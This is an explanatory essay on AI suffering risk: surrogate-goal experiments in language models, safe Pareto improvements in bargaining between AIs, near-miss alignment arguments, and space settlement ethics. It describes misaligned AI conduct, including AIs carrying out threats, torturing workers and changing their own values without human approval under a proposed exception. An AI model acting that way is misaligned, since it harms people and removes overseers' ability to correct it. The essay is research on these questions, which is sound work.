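Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each kind. Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate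 threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. That conversation contains no sign that the original threat was harmless.

The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

These results show that developers can give a model this behaviour in simple cases. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would choose to burn money when it could do real harm.

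### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without the change. It is "safe" because this holds however the parties would have bargained.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two parties who would otherwise go to war over some territory. They instead agree to a lottery in which each party's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units, the war would cost each side 20, and the first party would win with probability *p*:

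| | First party expects | Second party expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 100*p* − 20 | 100(1 − *p*) − 20 |
| Lottery | 100*p* | 100(1 − *p*) |

Each side gains 20 units whatever *p* is, so they have to agree on the odds but not on a fair division of the territory. AIs might reach agreement by simulating the war and accepting the result, provided the simulation contained no minds that suffered.

A safe Pareto improvement can also make a dangerous game less costly without changing how the players would play it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a version from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, a crash gives each driver −9 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The players agree to write down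 their choices first, and commit themselves to actions and payments that change every payoff *v* to

*v*′ = 0.5*v* + 2.5

If both now choose to dare, each expects −2 points instead of −9, and neither does worse in any other case. Each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so both should expect the same choices. But the players must be able to pay each other, and they need an extra option with a high combined payoff that one of them would never normally choose. They must also keep the danger partly real, so when both dare, they crash 5 times in 12 and swerve the rest of the time.

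An agent might still refuse a safe Pareto improvement for fear that agreeing will make others bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers to take part. The agents must choose their strategies independently, be able to read each other's programs, and expect nobody to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They can then do at least as well as if they had fully conceded to the other side's demands. In the extortion example, this would limit the aligned AI's loss to 10 units. However, real agents may commit at different times and may be unable to verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances.

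Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, which recreates the problem they were trying to solve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for these improvements in random two-player games of seven sizes, generating 50,000 games of each size. Letting players pay each other made improvements available much more often, but tended to make it harder for them to agree on one.

### The proposals to AI companies

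The Center on Long-Term Risk spent part of 2025 drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. In its review of that year, it also reported studying when attempts to promote these improvements might undermine them. At its February 2026 workshop on the proposals, outside participants recommended clarifying the theory and testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center published DiGiovanni's agenda in April.

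In the agenda, DiGiovanni asks companies to avoid closing off safe Pareto improvements by accident, and does not yet propose expensive changes to training. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no human would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, but developers would have to make sure that an AI could not use the exception to make other changes.

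DiGiovanni's main worry about backfiring is that an AI that expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict may demand more, much as insured drivers take more risks. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource instead of the 50% it would have demanded had it known that its rival would not take part. Other AIs might then refuse to cooperate, and conflict would become more likely. For the same reason, surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it decides what to demand. An AI that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal, has little to lose by being reckless. DiGiovanni also warns that attempts to keep safe Pareto improvements available could have "large and negative off-target effects", so he focuses on narrow failures in models' reasoning instead of their general bargaining style.

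By summer 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and was building a test of how well models understand the subject. It said a staff shortage was holding back progress, and it set up a four-week course to find more researchers. It has not reported in its updates that any company has adopted a proposal.

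### Whether capable AIs would fight

Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would, so one might expect highly capable AIs to find the agreement. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, compare this to the old puzzle of why intelligent, rational parties would fight wars that leave them all worse off. It could happen if one party reasons correctly from a mistaken belief, as the rival that wrongly saw a 20% chance of success did. More capable AIs would probably make fewer such mistakes and be better at verifying each other's commitments, and DiGiovanni expects that they will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort. The danger is greater earlier, when less capable AIs or the people in charge of them might make crude commitments that their successors cannot undo.

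Capability would help less if an AI wanted the conflict. Clifton and colleagues point out that a conflict humans would count as a loss may not be a loss for the AIs involved. In the payoff example, a spiteful rival might gain from carrying out its threat instead of losing 2 units. A policy of never giving in would not deter such a rival. A surrogate goal would help only if the rival enjoyed defeating that goal as much as causing real suffering.

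An aligned AI might also prevent conflicts between unaligned AIs, which Gloor lists as a possible source of astronomical suffering. Unaligned AIs would have no reason to threaten each other with torture, or to protect conscious beings caught up in their wars. An aligned AI could offer the unaligned AIs resources in exchange for fighting less destructively, or become powerful enough to stop the fighting.

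Whether aligning an AI with human values would reduce conflict overall depends on who else is powerful. If an aligned AI gained control of everything on Earth, the danger of extortion would disappear unless it met aliens. If every powerful AI shared humane values, none would want to carry out a threat of mass suffering, although AIs that served hostile governments could still threaten each other. The extortion argument is strongest when one AI shares human values and equally powerful rivals do not. Alignment methods could therefore increase this risk if only some developers used them, but would reduce it if all the leading developers used them to build AIs with humane values.

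## Whether alignment work raises or lowers suffering risk on balance

Whether alignment work increases suffering risk overall depends on how the suffering from near misses, reversed goals and threats compares with the suffering that an unaligned AI would cause. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) expects an unaligned AI to replace biological life with a great deal of digital life, some of which might suffer. He disputes the idea that such an AI would at least end suffering, which people often imagine because it would kill everything on Earth and mine other planets for materials.

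### Suffering under an unaligned AI

An AI that spread through space would need workers, such as robots to build factories and programs to do research. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have produced pain because it is the simplest way to guide an animal's behaviour. If so, an AI might also use pain to control its workers. Humans also evolved to feel empathy for one another, but an AI with no equals might have no reason to care how its workers felt. Writers on the subject call programs that suffer like this "suffering subroutines".

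The workers might feel little happiness to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that ran everything centrally would want its workers to react to danger, but it might have no reason to let them acquire friends or resources of their own. Switching off physical pain might not end their suffering. In Tomasik's example, a robot that felt nothing when it lost its head might still be very distressed that it could no longer serve its purpose.

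Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology and then delete them, or simulate evolution on many imaginary planets to estimate where it is likely to meet aliens. If the simulated animals could feel, each run would repeat the hunger, disease and predation of Earth's history. Tomasik thinks the AI might need large numbers of detailed simulations, because simple models can't predict the behaviour of some complex systems, perhaps including brains and ecosystems.

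Conflict could add to both. Gloor expects more sentient subprograms in a world of competing AIs than under a single one, because each AI would constantly have to model its rivals and react quickly to changes. Leighton and Veldran write that a misaligned AI could exploit people as resources, or hurt them to make them obey. Such suffering would reach an astronomical scale only if the AI kept vast numbers of people alive.

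### Doubts about the comparison case

All of this assumes that digital minds can suffer and that an indifferent AI would let them suffer whenever it was useful.

The first assumption depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that took no care to avoid causing suffering would probably create huge numbers of sufferers. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, sufferers may be much rarer. Gloor argues that the possible numbers are so large that even a 5% chance of digital suffering matters a good deal. But doubts about whether digital minds can suffer don't clearly favour either side of the comparison, since most victims of a near miss would probably be digital too.

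The second assumption is weaker than it looks, because an AI that was indifferent to suffering would not necessarily cause it. If machines without feelings could do the work with fewer resources, the AI would use those. Tomasik himself notes that once an AI had built its paperclip factories, they might run on a fixed process with simple machines, as most human factories do, with no predators, hunger or quarrels. He also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who observes that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need concentration. An AI that had mastered everything might face few such tasks. Tomasik still expects an AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and planning.

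The simulations might also be less detailed than he fears. When he wrote, simulating the folding of a single protein took a supercomputer, and he doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's physics exactly. Ecologists already get useful results from very rough models, and an AI might do the same. An animal represented by a few numbers in a population model would presumably feel nothing.

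In an online discussion of this question, one alignment researcher argued that minds that suffer are a very specific arrangement of matter, so an AI with a random goal would almost certainly create none, unless the AI itself could suffer. This is a good reason to think that whatever the AI ultimately makes, such as paperclips, would not suffer. It is less convincing as a reason to think that the AI would cause no suffering while making them, because pain could be useful in pursuing many different goals.

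### Tomasik's two totals

Tomasik made up numbers to compare a typical uncontrolled AI with a "human-inspired" one. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and higher ones mean more suffering.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and subprograms | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | (no figure) |
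| Simulations that people value for their own sake | (no figure) | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | (no figure) | 15 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | (no figure) | 3.2 |
| Discovering how to enlarge the universe and filling the new parts | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | (no figure) | −50 |
| Sum | 210 | 228.2 |

Human empathy makes the experiments less cruel, but human values also require more computation. A paperclip needs no computation once it exists, whereas a happy life has to be computed for as long as it lasts. The largest purely human category includes violent games with conscious monsters and simulated parties where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. Tomasik doesn't think most simulations would contain intense suffering, but people might run so many that the total suffering would still be large.

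The two sums are too close to support a conclusion. If we lowered the figure for valued simulations from 100 to 80, the uncontrolled AI would come out worse. The AI's type of goal changes the result more. An AI with the goal of minimizing something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe, and Tomasik guesses that this would turn the 100 units for enlarging the universe into a reduction of 50. The uncontrolled AI's sum would then fall to 60. He warns that the analysis has "huge error bars", and neither column includes near misses.

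DiGiovanni, who cites this essay, very tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AI settling space would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If so, even perfect alignment with ordinary human values would slightly increase suffering.

Gloor expects an aligned AI to do much better than an unaligned one if its goals include concern for suffering. It might still simulate history or use subprograms that could feel, but it would run fewer or rougher simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. Gloor and Tomasik disagree partly about what the AI is aligned with. Tomasik's human-inspired AI serves people as they are, including sadists, while Gloor describes a compassionate one.

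Even an AI that cared about suffering might decide that other things mattered more. Sotala and Gloor give the example of an AI that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. The AI might choose robots that suffered if they were quicker to develop than robots that didn't.

### The near-miss curve

In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, which describes how tax revenue depends on the tax rate. The government collects nothing at a rate of zero, and also nothing at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income. Revenue is highest somewhere in between.

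Near-miss risk is greatest at some point between no alignment work and perfect alignment work. With no work, developers would not be aiming at human values and would be unlikely to come close to them. With perfect work, they would give AI the values they intended. Further work therefore increases the risk if we have not yet reached the peak and reduces it if we have passed it.

A simple formula gives a curve of this shape. Let *a* run from 0 for no alignment work to 1 for perfect work. Suppose that *a* is both the probability that an AI's goals are at least close to human values and the probability that goals this close are exactly right. Then

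probability of a near miss = *a*(1 − *a*)

This is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25% when *a* is 0.5. The real curve need not be symmetrical, and Tomasik does not say where its peak is or where we are on it now.

He also warns that the curve covers only one kind of suffering risk, near-miss risk, so it can't show whether more alignment work increases suffering overall.

### When more work would increase suffering

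An illustration with invented numbers shows how the risks combine. Suppose that an unaligned AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 5 and an aligned AI causes 0.1. Alignment work makes an unaligned AI less likely. A share *s* of the probability that it moves goes to near misses, and the rest goes to aligned AI. For each unit of probability moved,

change in expected suffering = 5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) − 1 = 4.9*s* − 0.9

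Expected suffering rises only if *s* exceeds 0.9/4.9, or about 18%. For example, suppose the work cuts the chance of an unaligned AI by ten percentage points. If one of those points goes to near misses and nine go to aligned AI, expected suffering falls by 0.041 units. If three go to near misses, it rises by 0.057.

We can put the same numbers into the simple curve:

expected suffering = (1 − *a*) + 5*a*(1 − *a*) + 0.1*a*²

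The total rises from 1 unit to a peak of about 1.8 when *a* is about 0.41, which is earlier than the peak in near-miss risk, and falls back to 1 when *a* is about 0.82. Between those two values of *a*, expected suffering is higher than if nobody had ever worked on alignment, but each further step reduces it. Someone deciding what to do next should care about the direction of the curve, because nobody can undo past work.

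The 18% figure depends heavily on the assumption that an aligned AI causes only a tenth as much suffering as an unaligned one. Tomasik's calculations put the two close to equal. If they were equal, even a tiny share of near misses would make alignment work harmful by this measure.

It also depends on none of the near misses having a reversed goal. In his calculation about sign flips, Tomasik assumed that the future will by default contain a millionth of all possible suffering. If we treat the unaligned AI's 1 unit as that millionth, an AI with a fully reversed goal would cause a million units. Even a few such cases would greatly increase the average suffering from near misses.

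| Share of near misses with a fully reversed goal | Average suffering in a near miss | Share of moved probability above which the work does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.09% |

Nobody can measure shares this small, so we can't use the table to determine whether alignment work is harmful. Tomasik likewise thinks that reversed goals or similar but more realistic errors, even if very unlikely, might make near misses especially dangerous. The calculation also assumes that an unaligned AI could never seek suffering for its own sake. That is doubtful for systems trained on human writing, because they can take on malicious characters whether or not anyone has tried to align them.

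### Which side of the peak we are on

The argument that alignment work does harm is strongest if developers would otherwise build an AI with random goals. The alignment researcher who doubted that such an AI would create suffering minds also doubted that anyone would build one. All developers want their AI to do what they want, and will try the obvious ways of achieving that. Those methods should get the goals roughly right, though probably not exactly.

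The researcher compared alignment to throwing darts at a board where the bullseye is worth many points, some areas around it have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. Improving a little might hurt a player who would otherwise miss the board, but a player who will hit it anyway should try to get closer to the bullseye. On this view, we are already past the point where small improvements raise the risk, and careful alignment work mostly turns near misses into successes.

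Another participant was not persuaded. They argued that as an AI's goals get closer to human values, it may have more reason to create conscious beings, and other AIs may have more reason to threaten it. These dangers could keep growing until its goals match human values exactly. The first researcher conceded that an AI with a complete set of human values would bring some risks that other designs would not, but thought it was easy to find safety research without this drawback, such as studying what happens when a bit flips.

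Current practice supports part of the dartboard argument. Companies train their models to follow instructions and adopt particular values, so hardly anyone is building powerful AI without some attempt at alignment. Gloor argued that AI companies would still try to align their systems even if all the researchers who work on alignment to benefit the distant future stopped. Stopping would therefore not take us back to the safe end of Tomasik's curve, and it might leave the work to people who think less about the worst failures.

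In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests that people concerned with the distant future may now pay more attention to other dangers from AI partly because alignment seems more promising than it used to. That would put us further along the curve than in 2014, but not necessarily past its peak. Today's models are also far less powerful than the AI in these arguments, so a method that works on them might only come close to aligning a more capable system.

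### The doomed climber

Like Tomasik, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that partial success can be worse than none, though their argument is about AI disasters in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before falling, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

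Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at the first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

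The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilizing a scalpel, for instance, does not allow scalpels to become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, because its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they find it surprisingly difficult to refute. They also suggest in a footnote that the damage might have no upper limit, since an AI that could kill everyone might torture people forever instead.

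In Tomasik's argument, an AI becomes more dangerous as its goals approach human values, but the danger disappears if they match perfectly. In the climber argument, the danger instead grows with the AI's power and never disappears, however powerful the AI becomes.

Cappelen and colleagues respond to the optimistic view that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that precision gets harder as the target shrinks, while destruction needs no precision. They also argue that using AI to protect us from AI would not solve the problem, because the balance between protection and harm would fluctuate and a single bad moment could be disastrous.

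Another reply is that we should count all the disasters, not only the first. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it is obviously right to save the village if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues answer that we can't be as sure that later AI disasters will happen anyway, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They admit that the overall effect is complicated.

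This reply shows the argument's main weakness. Suppose that AI's capacity for harm doubles every year, and that safety measures delay the first disaster from year 3 to year 6. The first disaster is then eight times as bad. But if developers would have carried on after the disaster in year 3 and had the larger one in year 6 anyway, the safety measures prevented one disaster and made nothing worse. The argument therefore works only if an early disaster would stop AI development, or at least make it much safer. In that case, a similar argument would apply to suffering risk, since a failure by a weak AI could not fill galaxies with miserable minds.

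A third reply is to make failures less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against a very powerful AI, because some damage can't be undone and softening small failures may delay the large ones. But they make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit their harm. For example, handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might be safer even if she climbed higher.

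### What these writers conclude

Published assessments range from mildly favourable to undecided. Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that general alignment work seems likely to reduce suffering risk, because most people do not want suffering on a huge scale and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it.

Writing alone, Gloor was more cautious. He thought the worst near misses might contain more suffering than the average bad future, which makes the overall effect hard to judge for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. He concluded that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive when people pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they try hard to avoid them. He expected many researchers to try to avoid them anyway, since several layers of protection are sensible when a problem is unfamiliar and complex.

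In a later essay addressed to alignment researchers, Gloor said it was hard to tell whether additional alignment work increases or decreases suffering risk. He had also come to think the question was not very important, because if the good and bad effects are too closely balanced to tell which is larger, the net effect is probably small compared with what people could achieve by working on suffering risk directly. He recommended a combination of projects that together would make successful alignment more likely and reduce suffering risk, even if some of them did not do both.

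Tomasik has no firm opinion in his essay on Reducing Suffering, and his earlier essay left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. DiGiovanni's tentative view about unaligned AI is the least favourable to alignment, but he compared two kinds of space settlement and did not estimate the effect of further research. A slight difference between the two kinds of settlement could easily be smaller than the effect of making near misses less harmful.

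### Why the kind of work matters more than the amount

In the earlier invented example, an unaligned AI, a near miss and an aligned AI cause 1, 5 and 0.1 units of suffering. If their probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40%, expected suffering is 1.04 units. More general alignment work might change the probabilities to 40%, 12% and 48%, which would raise the total slightly, to 1.048. Other work might leave the probabilities alone but halve the suffering in a near miss, which would reduce the total to 0.79. The second project's effect is about 30 times as large, and there is no doubt that it reduces suffering. It could be much harder, but both Tomasik and Gloor think that people worried about near misses can achieve more by working on them directly than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

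Giving an AI good values is different from keeping it under human control. In his 2014 essay, Tomasik suggested that the danger may be greatest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to keep people in charge of it. If people were still in charge, they should notice if simulated humans were going mad and fix the problem. Research on control can therefore reduce the harm from a near miss even if it doesn't make the AI's goals more accurate.

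Gloor favours AI systems that accept correction or have limited tasks, because both would give people more time. He also favours an AI that works out what a human overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time, because it should make fewer bad decisions than one trained on quick reactions.

Developers can also influence what happens if they lose control of an AI completely. Tomasik would much rather they lost control of an AI whose goal is to minimize something than one whose goal is to maximize something, because an AI trying to eliminate cancer, for example, has less reason to fill the universe with computers. Someone who thinks alignment will probably fail can still work on making failure less harmful.

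Safeguards against suffering can backfire. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, rivals could try to control it by threatening to create suffering. They recommend research on bargaining between AI systems, on what suffering requires, and on whether minds could be motivated entirely by different degrees of happiness. They also want to prevent races between developers, which leave less time for these precautions. Gloor considers AI policy especially valuable for the same reason, and thinks people who mainly want to create a good future should support it just as strongly.

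## How a surviving civilization that settles space could multiply suffering

The survival claim does not depend on a faulty AI. People who kept full control of their machines might still take factory farms and wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds there and treat them badly. The argument that human survival would therefore increase suffering has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, it will probably settle space.
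2. Settlement would enormously increase the number of minds.
3. Many of those minds would suffer.
4. The good things in such a future would not outweigh their suffering.

The argument also assumes that nothing equally bad would happen without humans. Many people who hope for a large future accept the first two premises, so the dispute is mostly about the other two. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement would probably be good on most moral views that add up everyone's welfare, but not on views that give suffering a lot of extra weight. DiGiovanni defends the last two premises in a long reply.

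### From survival to settlement

A surviving civilization may never settle space, because interstellar travel may prove too hard or people may choose to stay on Earth. But even a small chance of settlement could account for almost all the minds we should expect to exist. Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 1% chance of settling space, and that settlement would multiply the number of minds by a million. The chance of settlement then adds 10,000 times Earth's number of minds to the expected total, while the 99% chance of staying on Earth adds less than one Earth's worth.

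If humanity stayed on Earth, the argument would fail and might even reverse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. If most wild animals have bad lives, this reduction is a benefit, and it may well matter more than the harm of factory farming, because there are far more wild animals than farmed ones.

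What counts as survival is also unclear. The philosopher Émile Torres notes that Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, humanity could survive as an AI that killed everyone and took our place. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of digital minds copied from human brains, and asks whether these people might still be human in some meaningful sense. The argument about suffering depends mainly on how many minds the settlers create and how they treat them, and little on what the settlers are made of.

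### How much each creature counts

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider what would happen if a civilization like ours spread through space without changing much. They start from Tomasik's estimates of how many animals there are today.

| Beings | Number for each human | Average welfare, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | Probably positive |
| Farmed land animals | 3–4 | Probably negative |
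| Farmed fish | About 13 | Probably negative |
| Vertebrates of all kinds | About 10,000 | Very unclear for wild animals, but potentially negative |
| Insects and spiders | 100 million to 10 billion | Very unclear, but potentially negative |

They expect animals to become less numerous relative to humans. Meat substitutes may become cheaper than farming, more people may come to care about farm animals, and wild populations have long been shrinking. None of this is certain, and meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years.

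The value of the whole population depends on how much weight each creature's experience gets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compared two weightings in a mathematical model. When they weight each creature by its number of neurons, the settled future has a positive value because happy humans outweigh the animals. The value becomes negative if they use the square root of that number, because the suffering of wild animals then outweighs human happiness.

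A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose that a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect. By neuron count, an insect then has a millionth of a human's weight. By the square root, it has a thousandth. Suppose also that the average human life is worth 1 unit, that the average insect life is worth −1 unit before weighting, and that there are *k* insects for each human. If *w* is the weight of an insect, then

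value per human = 1 − *k* × *w*

With 100,000 insects for each human, the value is +0.9 when weighted by neuron count and −99 when weighted by its square root. But there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for each human today, and at that ratio even weighting by neuron count gives −99. In this example, a good result requires both weighting by neuron count and a huge fall in the number of insects per person.

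Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in their model's inputs, which include the moral weight, average welfare and future numbers of insects, and the chance that people will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Changing these could reverse the result again. The model also leaves out digital minds, which could outnumber all animals. It is therefore weak evidence about whether such a future would be good or bad, but it does show how much the answer depends on insects and other wild animals.

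Even for humans, it is uncertain whether happiness outweighs suffering. Most people say in surveys that they are fairly content, and when researchers asked Americans how they felt at various moments, average happiness was 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. DiGiovanni replies that the main international survey leaves out people in prisons and psychiatric institutions. Many people whose lives contain more suffering than happiness may also stay alive because they fear death, have religious objections to suicide or do not want to hurt their families. Gloor adds that an engineer could design beings that always wanted to go on living even if they felt only agony, and their wish to live would not make their lives good.

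### Wild animals on other planets

People have reduced the number of wild animals on Earth, but they could create many more elsewhere. Settlers might introduce plants and animals to make a planet habitable, or run detailed simulations of nature. Most small animals have far more young than can survive, so a typical life is very short and may end painfully.

DiGiovanni uses a simple estimate to compare this danger with the good that humans might do for wild animals on Earth. Let 1 stand for all the suffering that Earth's wild animals would experience if humanity died out. Let *r* be the share of it that a surviving humanity would remove, *p* the probability that people would spread wildlife through space, and *N* the number of Earth-sized populations they would create. Then

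expected wild-animal suffering if humanity survives = (1 − *r*) + *p* × *N*

Survival increases the total whenever *p* × *N* is greater than *r*. DiGiovanni supposes that *p* is one in a million and *N* is a million, so *p* × *N* is 1, the equivalent of one more Earth. Even removing all wild-animal suffering on Earth would only cancel out this risk. DiGiovanni considers these numbers conservative. Bostrom has used a figure of 10¹³ stars for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. That is ten million stars for each of DiGiovanni's planets.

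The estimate assumes that the new populations, real or simulated, would suffer as much as Earth's animals and for as long. It also leaves out any happiness the animals have, which makes sense only for someone who gives suffering priority over happiness.

The greatest weakness is the probability, which is only a guess. If it were a hundred times lower, *p* × *N* would be 0.01, and survival would reduce wild-animal suffering as long as people removed more than 1% of it on Earth. But if settlers spread wildlife at all, they might create far more than a million populations.

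DiGiovanni also doubts that people would remove much wild-animal suffering by default. Factory farming could end because alternatives became cheap and convenient, but helping wild animals would take a large, coordinated effort. Conservationists would probably resist it, and even many vegans who object to farming on moral grounds oppose intervening in nature. The long decline in wild habitats may not continue either, since forests have begun to grow back in some rich countries.

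### The case for optimism about future values

These estimates assume that people will keep wanting roughly what they want now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is more general. They expect future agents, human or not, to have very powerful tools for getting what they want, so the value of the future depends largely on what that is.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with those we would have after long reflection. The two might largely agree, be unrelated, or be opposed, in which case future agents would seek the very things we would most want to prevent. They consider opposition very unlikely because only a few of the things an agent could want are the reverse of what we want. A paperclip maximizer, for example, wants paperclips but has no objection to happy people.

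They also give reasons to expect some agreement. Future agents will probably know more than we do, reason better and have more time for moral philosophy. Most people today would prefer others to be happy, all else equal, and far fewer want others in general to suffer. Societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them, so people are more likely to be punished for cruelty than for kindness.

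Agents who are indifferent to suffering could still cause a great deal of it, as people do today through factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that creating happiness deliberately is much more efficient than creating suffering by accident. A mind built to do a job would feel only as much as the job required, whereas a mind built for happiness could feel as much happiness as possible. Humans are far from that maximum. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of our experience is intensely happy.

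Suppose, for illustration, that future agents spend 1 of every 100 units of resources on minds designed for happiness, and that this produces 1,000 units of happiness. The other 99 go to work that incidentally causes 5 units of suffering per unit spent, or 495 in total. If happiness and suffering are weighted equally, this small amount of altruism would be enough to make the future good on balance. But if the agents spent only a tenth as much on happiness, they would produce 100 units of it and about 500 of suffering.

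Deliberate cruelty could produce misery just as efficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 10 to 1 is the most we should expect, partly because people who mean well may increase suffering by creating more life. If happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce, someone who weighs the two equally would judge the future good at either ratio, but someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight would not.

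### The case for pessimism

The third premise would be true if future agents treated some minds as badly as people now treat farm animals, even if those agents were not cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. They expect moral progress to end or improve the system. DiGiovanni agrees that this is plausible, but doubts that factory farming will be the only case of its kind. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering that humans cause, and would have been badly wrong, because industrial farming then expanded enormously.

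People could also mistreat digital minds, which may seem even stranger to us than animals do and whose owners would profit from ignoring their interests. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat minds we regard mainly as tools. He also cites the philosopher Todd May, who thinks people torment so many animals, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. The precedent is worrying, but it comes from a single species over a short part of its history, during which concern for others has also grown.

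Competition could increase suffering by favouring whichever values spread fastest. A group that wanted to fill the universe with life, regardless of its quality, might settle more space than a group that first considered whether the new lives would be good. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that competition will instead favour patience. Selfish people mostly care about their own lifetimes, but someone who wants to improve the distant future has a reason to save resources, gain influence and resist groups that expand without restraint. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks altruists would be only slightly worse at settling space than agents who cared only about expansion.

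Tomasik accepts the logic of Christiano's argument but is reluctant to rely on it. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. DiGiovanni adds that patient agents need not be kind, since a paperclip maximizer would be patient and an immortal dictator might be too. People who care about the distant future tend to be altruistic today, but that may change once selfish people can expect to live long enough to enjoy it.

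Another reason for pessimism is that suffering may be easier to produce than anything very good. Many people think a good life requires freedom, knowledge, real relationships and achievements as well as pleasure, and would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. But intense pain seems very bad on its own. If an excellent future required ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten would be only about 11%. Futures that fell short might contain little that these people valued but plenty of suffering.

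This argument is much weaker for people who think happiness is the only good, since happiness may be about as simple as suffering. And even if excellent futures are rare, they could contain enough value to make up for the rest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on this point. They claim that good futures will contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, though not that most futures will be good. Their reason is that agents in good futures will be trying to create value, while agents in bad ones will mostly be pursuing something else.

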